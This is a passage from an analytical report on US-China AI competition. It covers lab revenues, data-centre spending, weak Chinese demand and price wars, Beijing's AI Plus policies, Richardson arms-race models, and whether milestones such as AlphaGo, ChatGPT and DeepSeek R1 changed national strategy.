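Other pressures could slow the build-out. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. It increased by $10 billion in October, a rate that would compound to about 48% over three months, so growth had not slowed further by then. Anthropic nevertheless warns in a filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). One reason is price cuts, which Anthropic estimates reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

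OpenAI's revenue growth almost stopped in October and November, at least by its own measure. It also cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by early November. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it isn't about to run out of money. But when news of its flat revenue came out on December 4, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, fell by 12%.

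The cloud companies have less spare cash than before. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter. Microsoft is in better shape, and some of its rivals are turning to lenders and investors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

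Local opposition to data centres and Sanders's call for a moratorium on building them haven't been enough to reduce total spending so far, since the four companies' combined forecast rose during 2026. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies. If a town refuses a data centre, the company may build it in the next town after some delay, but a state or national moratorium would be much harder to avoid.

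Voters who dislike AI can still use it at work. Their employers' spending on AI speeds up its development, and this takes effect much sooner than their votes, which may slow it down.

### If China dropped out

If Chinese labs stopped developing new models in 2027 and everyone in Washington knew it, American companies would still want programming tools, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete to sell them. Anthropic would still owe about $70 billion over the first 12 months of its contracts, many of which require minimum payments even for capacity it doesn't use. The build-out would very probably continue, at least until sales or investment fell short of the companies' expectations.

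These contracts also make a voluntary slowdown more expensive than it was when Amodei called for one in September. If Anthropic paused training new models, it could still use the computers to run its existing models for customers. But it would have to find enough extra customers for those older models to fill data centres it ordered for much more powerful ones.

China's absence would probably matter more in politics than in business. Opponents of data centres would have an easier time in Congress if supporters couldn't point to China. American labs would face less pressure to cut prices. Some military orders might disappear, but they are small next to commercial sales. In Richardson's terms, the constant *c* accounts for most of American investment in AI, and the reaction to China, *k*, mainly affects how willing the government is to restrain that investment.

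This conclusion is firmer for data centres than for frontier research. A data centre can run existing models for customers or train a more powerful one, and only training does much to bring AGI closer. Anthropic's spending on computing covers both. Finding out how much of the race American customers are paying for would require knowing how each lab divides its computing power between running and training models, and how much business it would lose by releasing its next model a year later.

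## Demand for AI in China

Chinese AI companies have hundreds of millions of users but earn little from them. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's has 170 million and DeepSeek's has 130 million, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese news report on a study by the research group Epoch AI. ByteDance's cloud business handled almost half of the language-model traffic on China's public clouds in 2025 but earned only about $221 million that year from selling access to models. Anthropic earned more than six times as much in one quarter of 2025.

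Chinese AI developers' revenue grew quickly in 2026 but stayed far below that of their American rivals. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that seven leading Chinese developers were earning about $10.7 billion a year from their models between March and August, while OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning more than $100 billion, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). ByteDance earned the most of the seven, about $4 billion, followed by Alibaba with $2.4 billion.

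This comparison makes China look somewhat weaker than it is, because it mostly counts what ByteDance and Alibaba earn by selling access to models. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $7.3 billion a year at that rate. The American total is also incomplete because it leaves out Google and Microsoft, so correcting both sides would probably still leave a large gap.

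### Salaries, prices and competition

The investor Jun Xu thinks low wages explain China's weak demand for AI. In his view, the market for AI is roughly as large as the cost of the office work that AI could do, and Chinese office workers earn less than American ones. "China's AI problem isn't chips or models or supply—it's demand," he says in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026).

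AI engineers in China earn about $57,000 a year, so the coding tool in the earlier example would be worth up to $5,700 a year to their employer, against $20,000 in America. The American figure is three and a half times as high per worker, but the gap should be smaller for the whole country because China has many more workers. Ordinary software fits this quite well, since Ngai and Leung put the Chinese software market at about a quarter of the American one. But Chinese AI revenue is only about a tenth of the American figure, so wages can't fully explain the gap.

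Chinese AI companies don't seem to have an unusually small share of users who pay. About 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT's users that year. MiniMax also sells its apps abroad, so this is only a loose guide to Chinese consumers. Prices differ more. A standard plan for MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8), and a subscription to Zhipu's chatbot costs about $12, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

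Prices for businesses have fallen much further. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek set off a 92% fall in 2024 in the price developers pay to use models through their own software. By late 2025 DeepSeek charged about a twentieth of ChatGPT's price. Chinese wages didn't fall by 92% in 2024, so competition among suppliers must explain much of this drop, and Xu is wrong to rule out supply. At such low prices, a supplier may earn almost nothing from a factory that values its model highly.

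Publishing a model's weights increases competition, because other companies can then run the same model and undercut its maker. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and sold access to the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. A day later 12 other companies were selling it there, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. Total use of the model rose by 17% in that time, but Zhipu's share of it fell from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

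Another explanation, from 虎嗅网's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026), is that the typical Chinese business customer is a manufacturer or wholesaler with thin profits and little to gain from a chatbot, whereas America has more software and finance companies that can afford to pay. This is compatible with Xu's argument, and the article also attributes part of MiniMax's trouble to the price war. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's revenue from businesses increased eightfold, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, dropped to 18%, compared with 26% for Zhipu and about 65% for Anthropic.

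Low salaries reduce the value of AI, and that value falls further if an employer doesn't turn the time saved into lower costs or more output. Ngai and Leung write that large Chinese companies, especially state-owned ones, value having many employees and resist automation. Local officials have similar incentives. Their superiors judge them on job creation, the growth of business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, Graylin and colleagues report. An official who wants both more AI and more jobs will tend to favour uses of AI that add something new over those that replace workers.

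Graylin and colleagues found that text models and general assistants earn little in China, but Chinese consumers and businesses pay for video generation. A studio can sell the videos a model makes, so the model's value to the studio doesn't depend on an office worker's salary. In the first quarter of 2026, Chinese studios released about 128,000 very short dramas, over 95% of them made with AI, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. The studios buy advertising on ByteDance's video app to find viewers, and one industry insider put this spending at up to 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day.

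Demand may also be growing faster than Xu's argument suggests. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, had annualized revenue of $74 million in January 2026 and $1.6 billion in August. KrASIA's *China’s Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR after 15-fold growth* quotes an investor who had not expected the company to pass $1 billion until the end of the year. But an increasing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad, so growth like Zhipu's doesn't show that Chinese businesses have become much more willing to pay.

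### Building ahead of the customers

Chinese companies are building data centres despite low revenue. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that China's capital spending on AI will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), based on 13 listed firms including Alibaba, Tencent and the big telecoms companies. It puts American data centre investment at around $800 billion. Moody's, the credit rating agency, forecasts a similar $140–165 billion a year for China's leading technology companies in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026).

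The Chinese build-out is more speculative than the American one relative to sales. Chinese companies are investing about $13 for every dollar of annual revenue that the seven developers earn from models. The American figure, based on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, is under $8. These ratios are crude, because the same data centres also serve online shops, advertising and ordinary cloud customers.

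Chips are the best-known limit on Chinese AI spending, but money is now a limit too. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. If chips were the only limit, these companies would have cash left over. Tencent cut its investment in 2025 because it couldn't get enough chips, but the supply has since improved. Weak household spending also holds AI back indirectly, because the big companies pay for data centres partly with profits from online shopping and advertising.

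### How the state tries to create demand

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the guideline for AI+ (also called AI Plus) in August 2025. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) gives its targets as over 70% penetration of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the 2030 target as covering 90% of wide swaths of the economy, but a target for devices and agents is easier to meet. A household that replaces an old phone with one that has a built-in assistant may count towards the target even if nobody uses the assistant.

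In a second policy, from June 2026, eight government departments led by the commerce ministry aim to help consumers buy AI phones, televisions, glasses, cars and elder-care robots. Geopolitechs' *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People* explains that the policy treats consumer spending as a way to improve the technology, because sales pay for research and use produces data. The policy is also meant to revive weak household spending, which Beijing would want to do even if it had no rival in AI.

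| Instrument | What it pays for |
| --- | --- |
| AI Plus guideline | Little directly. It sets targets and tells ministries and cities to find uses for AI, supply computing power and data, and write standards |
| Trade-in subsidies | Part of the price when a household replaces an old device with an AI product |
| Loan subsidies | Part of the interest on consumer loans |
| Local vouchers and other support | Part of a firm's bill for computing power or use of a model; also office space and help with logistics |
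| Purchases by state firms and agencies | Custom models, often installed on the customer's own computers |
| Pilot bases | Places to test AI in factories, energy, transport and healthcare before other firms buy it |
| State investment funds | Shares in AI and chip companies |

Most of this money does not go to the companies that build leading language models. Trade-in subsidies mainly help manufacturers of phones, cars and appliances, and only some of these pay a lab for its model. The pilot bases, of which China has more than 30, reduce the risk of being the first customer, but they don't make anyone buy afterwards. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that one in Jinan, run by a subsidiary of the server maker Inspur, plans 20 demonstrations of AI in industrial software.

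Purchases by state firms help the labs more, but Zhipu's experience shows their limits. Installing models for government agencies, state companies and banks made up 74% of its revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of about 49%. One customer, a city-owned company in Hangzhou, wanted models for public transport, flood control and the upkeep of roads and bridges. Each job needed its own installation and maintenance, so the cost per job didn't fall much as sales grew. Zhipu deliberately shrank the business to 13.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 and moved towards standard cloud services, where its margins were lower but it could serve many more customers. Facial-recognition firms gained more from their police contracts because they could reuse the work in commercial products.

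### What the adoption figures measure

Official figures make these policies sound successful already. On 1 December 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported data from the planning agency that put the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%. Four days earlier, Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026) had put the share of large industrial enterprises that had adopted AI at more than 30%.

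The second figure is a share of firms, although a firm could presumably count as an adopter after putting AI on a single production line. Xinhua doesn't define the first figure, which might be the share of key industries, or of types of task within them, in which somebody uses AI. That share could exceed 80% even if most firms used no AI. The key industries may also include finance and telecoms, where adoption is easier than in a steel mill. The second figure is more informative because it is clearer what it counts, and it suggests that more than half of large industrial firms could still be without AI.

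Xinhua's analysis also cites an International Labour Organization study that found efficiency gains of 30% to 100% in core workflows at Chinese enterprises. Companies that gain a lot from AI are the most likely to adopt it early, so later adopters will probably see smaller gains.

Figures for the size of China's AI industry also need care because they cover much more than models. Xinhua values the country's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan ($179 billion) in 2025, and the government wants AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. TechNode (2025) breaks down the 2024 total of just over 900 billion yuan. Models accounted for 31.5 billion, or about 3.5%, and infrastructure for about a third. Most of the rest came from applications, where AI phones, computers and connected cars were driving growth. If China meets its 2030 target mainly through sales of cars and phones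 with AI in them, its frontier labs could still be losing money.

### Apps, electric cars and language models

Singer doubts that AI Plus will work. It copies a formula from the mid-2010s, when the government called for internet services throughout the economy, private investors and local governments paid for thousands of attempts, and enough of them succeeded. Singer argues that AI is different. Payment and food-delivery apps already worked and only needed money to find more users, whereas a hospital may need months or years of work to fit AI to its own procedures and systems. There was also less money for that work, because venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had dropped by nearly half in early 2025 and indebted local governments could not easily replace it.

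Singer's second reason now looks weaker. According to PitchBook (2026), investors put $10.5 billion into Chinese AI start-ups in 2025 and $9.1 billion more by 12 April 2026. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan from private investors and share sales in the first eight months of 2026, up from 9 billion in all of 2025. But the money went to relatively few companies, and the average deal, calculated from PitchBook's figures, grew from about $10 million to $32 million. Funding for four labs doesn't solve the hospital's problem, so Singer's first reason still stands. The funding may not last, since by October MiniMax's shares had fallen almost 90% from their peak and Zhipu's more than 80%.

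Others expect China to dominate AI as it came to dominate electric cars, batteries and solar panels, after years of state support. The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance* (2026) argues that Beijing is trying to repeat that success by speeding up deployment until Chinese firms dominate the industry. The state has enough money to wait for results. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade. It also found that the funds reached poorer regions that private funds avoid, and that firms grew faster after receiving their money.

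The comparison with solar panels fits some kinds of AI better than others. Solar panels need little adaptation to each customer, they become cheaper as factories make more of them, and the manufacturer gets paid for every one. Robots and self-driving cars are similar in most of these ways. Language models are less similar, because adapting one to a hospital takes skilled labour each time, every use requires computing power, and another company may collect the payment if the model's weights are public. State money also seems likely to go elsewhere. Rhodium Group expects it to stay focused on chips, and state-backed investors already provide 47% of the funding for chips and servers.

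Chinese developers have already moved towards the kinds of AI where the comparison works best. A RAND study of 1,181 AI developers, reproduced by Zhou (2026) in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, found more Chinese firms in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy, and more American firms in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity. About a fifth of the firms in each country develop foundation models, the general models that others build on. We would expect this difference in industries from Scherer's work on demand and patents.

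### Efficient models and foreign customers

A company has to make its models cheap to run if it earns little from each user, and cheap to train if it can't afford as many chips as its rivals. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Export controls also press Chinese companies to be efficient, so it is hard to say how much of their efficiency comes from weak demand. The 2024 price war at least shows that selling to Chinese businesses was enough to force down prices.

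Releasing open weights is a cheap way to advertise. One founder told Ngai and Leung that Chinese firms use them to attract users around the world and then release better closed models later. The strategy suits Alibaba better than Zhipu because Alibaba rents out the computers on which customers run Qwen, DeepSeek and other models, so it gets paid no matter who made the model. Graylin and colleagues report that lab leaders said they had faced no government pressure to close their weights. Graylin thinks commerce drives openness more than politics does, although Xi Jinping has also praised openness.

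Foreign use of these models is now very large. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that from 7 to 13 September 2026, developers on OpenRouter ran 61.2 trillion tokens (the chunks of text companies use to measure usage) through Chinese models and 21.8 trillion through American ones. By mid-November the Chinese figure had almost doubled to 119.1 trillion. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare prices, so these figures are weak evidence about the whole market. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate American businesses' spending on AI, even though more of these businesses are becoming open to Chinese models.

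By the latest available counts, Chinese firms had earned much less from their popularity abroad. Only four of the world's 100 privately held AI apps with the highest recurring revenue were Chinese in August 2025, and they earned 1.23% of the group's recurring revenue, according to The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025). The American company Fireworks AI, which runs Chinese open models for large businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to an investor cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*. That is about as much as DeepSeek or Moonshot earns.

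The labs are trying to collect more of this money. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a commercial agreement, and Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from it. Amazon began offering a Zhipu model in October 2026 and will share the revenue with Zhipu. Other start-ups sell labour-saving services where labour is expensive. 01.AI supplied a mining company in Perth, Australia, with agents that schedule trains, write purchase orders and assign trucks.

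Governments in both countries can restrict Chinese labs' foreign sales. Several American states have banned DeepSeek from government computers, and in July 2026 Chinese authorities were reportedly considering limits on exports of the country's best models. Such limits would cut Chinese labs off from their best source of growth.

### Whether demand drives the strategy

Rhodium Group's report *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* treats demand as a Chinese strength, because a protected home market gives firms the scale to cut costs and pay for research. This argument is convincing for robots, cars and devices. For language models, the home market has supplied users and data but not much money, and neither companies nor officials are acting as if that will change soon. Firms are investing far ahead of their sales and looking for customers abroad, and the government is subsidising purchases that too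 few people were making on their own.

Weak demand explains the form of China's AI strategy better than it explains why China has one. It helps explain why the government pushes adoption so hard and why the labs publish cheap, efficient models. But Beijing set out to lead the world in AI in 2017, before anyone knew how much chatbots would earn, and it has reasons for wanting AI that don't depend on sales, such as an ageing workforce and military power.

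In the model with customers, this means China's domestic return to speed, *g*, is probably low for frontier language models. With *g* at 0.5, China would be in a trust dilemma and would hold back if America did. Foreign customers could change that, because some would switch to Chinese labs if only the American labs slowed down. In the same example, China would do better by racing against a careful America if those customers were worth more than 0.5 per round. If both countries raced, neither would win many customers from the other, so both would still prefer joint restraint to a race. China would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, partly because its weak home market has pushed Chinese labs to compete for the customers that American labs now serve.

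## Whether the rival's milestones move national strategy

If customers and domestic politics explain most of what each country does in AI, a striking new model from one country should change little in the other. Politicians usually say instead that a rival's breakthrough shocks the government into responding. Five episodes between 2016 and 2026 allow a rough test of that claim, though older research on arms races shows how hard it is to get a clear answer.

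### Richardson's equations

Richardson's equation, described earlier, has three terms: a reaction to the rival's arms, a drag from the country's own burden and a constant for every other motive. With *x* for country A's level of effort and *y* for country B's, the two countries' equations are:

rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *c*

rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *d*

(The constant *c* has nothing to do with the cost of added risk, which has the same letter in the RAND model.)

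If A's build-up is purely domestic, *k* is zero and A's effort settles at *c*/*a* whatever B does. If it is purely reactive, *c* is zero and A builds only in response to B, so two purely reactive countries that both started with nothing would never build anything.

Most real cases presumably lie in between. Suppose both countries have a burden of 0.5 and a constant of 10. If neither reacts to the other, each country's effort settles at 20. If each also reacts with a strength of 0.25, both efforts settle at 40, and A's would fall to 20 if B stopped all effort. So half of A's effort is due to the rivalry. For two identical countries, that share is *k*/*a*, the reaction strength divided by the burden. If *k* is at least as large as *a*, the efforts never settle and keep growing until something outside the model stops them.

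When a rival reaches a milestone, *y* jumps, and a country with a large *k* speeds up at once. It should also slow down when the rival has a setback. A country with a *k* of zero doesn't react to either.

A new AI model shows everyone what the technology can do and what people might pay for, so it can raise *c* as well as *y*. This was mostly not true of warships. A Chinese company that copied ChatGPT because it expected to sell a chatbot would have done the same if a Canadian company had released ChatGPT. A quick response to a foreign milestone is therefore not enough to show that rivalry caused the response.

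### What Cold War studies found

Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of the two alliances that went on to fight the First World War. Both budgets grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, which he took as support. But Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020) that lobbies inside each country could produce the same curve, as could two countries reacting to a third. AI spending has also risen steeply in the United States and China, and we can learn equally little about *k* from that.

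Later researchers had longer data series and better statistics, and many found little sign of a race. Ostrom (1977), in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models*, forecast American defence spending from 1954 to 1973 with a Richardson model and with a model of organisational politics inside the US government. Neither model did better than the other or than a naive model. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, examined 12 pairs of countries commonly described as racing. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was statistically independent. The other pairs showed some interaction, but it didn't fit Richardson's equations.

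The answer also depended on what researchers measured. Ward (1984), in *Differential Paths to Parity*, studied the superpowers from 1952 to 1978. The Soviet Union appeared to be spending more each year regardless of what the United States did when judged by budgets alone, but racing to catch up when judged by stocks of weapons.

Ward's result also shows why the coefficients are hard to interpret. If A reacts to the gap between the two countries, its reaction term is *k*(*y* − *x*). Expanding this term gives Richardson's equation with *a* + *k* in place of *a*, so an estimate of the burden term can partly measure how hard a country is trying to catch up.

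*U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate* (Ostrom and Marra, 1986), which Ostrom co-wrote later, is the main counterexample. It found that the United States did react to estimated Soviet spending, and that this reaction accounted for a very substantial part of the American increases after 1978. But American agencies produced the estimates, and the missile gap of the late 1950s showed that such estimates could be badly wrong in a direction that suited the agency. A reaction to an inflated estimate has both foreign and domestic causes.

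Smith concludes that most surveys find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit such an equation from 1962 until about the time both went nuclear, when the relationship seems to have broken down. Researchers also have to choose the measure, the exchange rate, the time lag and the control variables. If the model doesn't fit, any of those choices could be the reason, and a determined researcher can keep changing them until it does.

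Nobody has a series for AI long enough to repeat these studies. The alternative is to look closely at what happened around individual milestones and ask four things:

- Did the response start after the milestone, allowing for the time it takes to write a policy?
- Does its content address what the rival had done?
- Did anyone commit new money?
- Had the government or the companies already planned it?

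### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and China published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017. The China analyst Elsa Kania wrote in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018) that by July 2016 central authorities had approved the drafting of the plan, and that AlphaGo's win seems to have been part of the reason. According to Quartz, two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that defeats at Go played a role.

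The timing fits Lee Sedol's defeat better than AlphaGo's later win over China's own champion, Ke Jie, which is also part of the legend. Kai-Fu Lee notes in *China*, an excerpt from a book on AI, that the plan came out less than two months after the Ke Jie match. By then its drafters had been at work for about ten months.

Baidu and the Chinese government were already promoting AI before either match. Baidu opened a deep learning institute in 2013. In 2015 its chief executive, Robin Li, proposed a "China Brain" programme of heavy state investment in AI, which the eventual plan resembled. That year the government also included AI in its Internet Plus policy, though only as the 11th item, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*.

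In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the Chinese government issued a three-year plan for AI in homes, cars, drones and robots. CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, shows that officials wrote it to carry out the 2015 policy, although the date alone makes it look like a response to AlphaGo.

There is also some evidence that China's government was slow to react to AlphaGo's win in March 2016, which people have called its "Sputnik moment". In August 2016 China's five-year science plan named 15 "megaprojects", including big data and robotics, but not AI. The science ministry did not announce AI as the 16th until May 2017. Officials may have settled the first list before AlphaGo's win, but they could still have added AI before the plan came out.

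The plan's stated reasons support both readings. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan first describes AI as a new focus of international competition and notes that developed countries are trying to seize the initiative. It then cites economic growth, an ageing population, the environment and social stability.

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) puts more weight on the second group. Creemers argues that foreigners tend to look for how Chinese policy affects them, while Chinese planners concentrate on problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare. Triolo and Webster add a bureaucratic motive. China's science ministry was losing influence, and a national AI programme gave it something to run.

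The plan's research agenda also looks less like a response to AlphaGo than one might expect. The plan drew on strategy research led by the engineer Yunhe Pan. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, mentions AlphaGo as an impressive example but argues mostly from Chinese demand, including more than 330 cities that were building "intelligent city" systems. The plan includes all five research directions that Pan proposed, which cover big data, crowd intelligence, several media at once, people working with machines, and autonomous systems. Pan also thought machines were unlikely to surpass general human intelligence within 60 years, so he was not trying to win a race to AGI.

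Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The low figure for 2016 suggests that investors didn't rush into AI straight after Lee Sedol's defeat. The 2017 figure covers the whole year, so it doesn't show how much they invested before the plan came out in July. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set targets.

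Public money is harder to trace. Local governments made large promises, including a 13.8 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) AI park in Beijing. But the government venture funds that backed AI belonged to a system dating from 2005, which Singer and Sheehan say the plan redirected without creating new financial mechanisms. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated with low to moderate confidence that public spending on AI research was a few billion dollars in 2018. They were more confident that it was not tens of billions. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre, concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the wider total outside defence.

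In 2018 a US Air Force general cited a forecast that China would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020. MIT Technology Review couldn't establish where the number came from, but the forecast added to fears in Washington that America was losing. Americans were reacting to an estimate of a rival's spending, as they had with the Soviet budgets that Ostrom and Marra studied.

AlphaGo probably brought China's plan forward and gave it a higher rank. China would very likely have had a national AI strategy even without AlphaGo, given Internet Plus, Robin Li's proposal and Pan's research.

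### ChatGPT and China's 2023 rules

Singer and Sheehan write that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed Chinese leaders how far their country had fallen behind despite years of investment. But the Chinese regulator's first move was to propose stricter rules. Its April 2023 draft required training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer could have guaranteed.

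Scholars objected in public and companies, above all Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final rules in July were much milder. The economic planning agency signed them second, after the internet regulator, and in China the order of signatures reflects influence. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, titled an analysis with the Party phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Beijing also put off its plans for a general AI law.

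The content fits a government that wanted its companies to catch up. But the same nine months brought American chip controls, protests against pandemic lockdowns, the slowest economic growth in decades apart from 2020, and youth unemployment of 21.3%. Any of these could have led officials to treat a promising industry more favorably, and the dates aren't enough to tell which causes mattered.

Some of China's response to ChatGPT drew on earlier work. The regulator adapted its existing algorithm registry for chatbots. Baidu released a limited version of its own chatbot in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, so it had presumably been developing the model for some time. Singer and Sheehan document a change in regulation but don't identify a surge of public money set off by ChatGPT.

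### Four periods of Chinese AI policy

Singer and Sheehan see this episode as part of a cycle in which Beijing loosens control of AI when it feels technologically weak and needs growth, and tightens control when it feels strong. The growth figures below are theirs.

| Period | Policy | Economy | How Beijing saw its position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Heavy investment, few rules | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Behind, catching up |
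| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Fines, investigations, rules on algorithms and deepfakes | 2.3% growth in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Largely caught up |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Softer rules, more say for economic planners | 3.1% growth in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Behind again |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Some tightening, and a push to spread AI | Weak, with AI venture funding down almost half in early 2025 | Close to the frontier |

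They describe the current period as the first since 2017 in which confidence and growth have moved in opposite directions. The first period doesn't fit that claim well, because growth was healthy while Beijing thought it was behind, so the two factors already pointed in different directions. Policy was loose then, as the perceived gap would predict.

The economy explains the second period no better. Beijing suspended the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, in late 2020, even though China grew by only 2.3% that year. Growth recovered to 5.4% in 2023, but officials did not become as strict again in 2024. So the perceived gap with America fits all three completed periods, while growth clearly fits only the slump of 2022.

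This is weaker evidence than it seems that Beijing was reacting to the United States. The first period may have had few rules because there was little to regulate. Chatbots as capable as ChatGPT did not exist yet, and officials had only begun to worry about recommendation algorithms. The crackdown hit private tutoring as hard as technology, and catching up with the United States is not a plausible reason to close tutoring companies. Xi's wish to control private business would explain why it hit both.

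The reasoning could also be circular. We can't observe how confident Beijing feels, and if we infer its confidence from how strictly it regulates, no regulatory decision could disprove the theory. Singer and Sheehan do have some independent signs, such as China's lead in facial recognition and in the number of AI publications, but these describe the industry and are only indirect evidence of what leaders thought of it.

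The current period should be the best test because Beijing has reason to tighten control when the gap is small and loosen it when the economy is weak, and both conditions now hold. So far it has done some of each, requiring labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 while promoting AI Plus. Companies registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, but that was before the period began. Perhaps the gap determines how closely officials watch the leading labs and the economy determines how hard they push adoption, but four periods are too few to establish that.

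### DeepSeek's R1 and the American response

R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, was the first Chinese model to alarm Washington. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. Companies soon cited DeepSeek in their lobbying.

American policy changed much less than the talk. Before the crash, Trump had already revoked Biden's order on AI safety and, on 23 January, ordered officials to write an AI action plan. Both steps followed from the election. When the plan came out in July, its support for open-weight models best matched what DeepSeek had done, but the Commerce Department had advised against restricting such models a year earlier, under Biden.

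Companies were also committing money before the panic over R1. Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, on 21 January, one day after R1's release and too soon to have planned it in response. Google and Amazon announced big increases in early February, but they publish their spending plans at that time every year.

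It isn't clear whether R1 should have raised or lowered spending. Investors sold Nvidia's shares because they thought an efficient Chinese model meant that AI would need fewer chips. Others argued that more people would use cheaper AI, which would increase demand for chips, or that America had to spend more to stay ahead. If either a rise or a fall would have counted as a reaction to DeepSeek, the rise that occurred is poor evidence that DeepSeek caused it.

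R1 probably did affect what American companies released. Within two weeks, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 the company published its first open-weight language models since 2019. This looks more like a company protecting its position with developers than a country responding to a threat, though it could be both.

The clearest change in government behaviour after R1 was in China, and it was a response to a Chinese success. Singer and Sheehan report that leaders invited AI executives to high-level Party meetings and that local authorities and state companies rushed to use DeepSeek's models. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening the company's investors, and some of its staff gave up their passports.

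### Mythos, Kimi K3 and a country's own models

Something similar happened in the United States in 2026. The administration had resisted regulating AI for fear of losing to China. Then an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, proved so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the White House began, in effect, to approve frontier models before release, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

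Beijing's response to Mythos was cautious and mostly verbal. In June 2026 a vice minister at the planning agency spoke of strengthening prevention and exploring cooperation on AI oversight. In July Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The same month, Xi told the Shanghai AI conference that AI must remain under human control and called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response.

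Singer and Sheehan had listed those last three measures a year earlier as things China was already pursuing. Xi had also warned the Politburo in 2025 about AI's unprecedented risks. Officials therefore had these ideas before Mythos, though it may have made them take the ideas more seriously.

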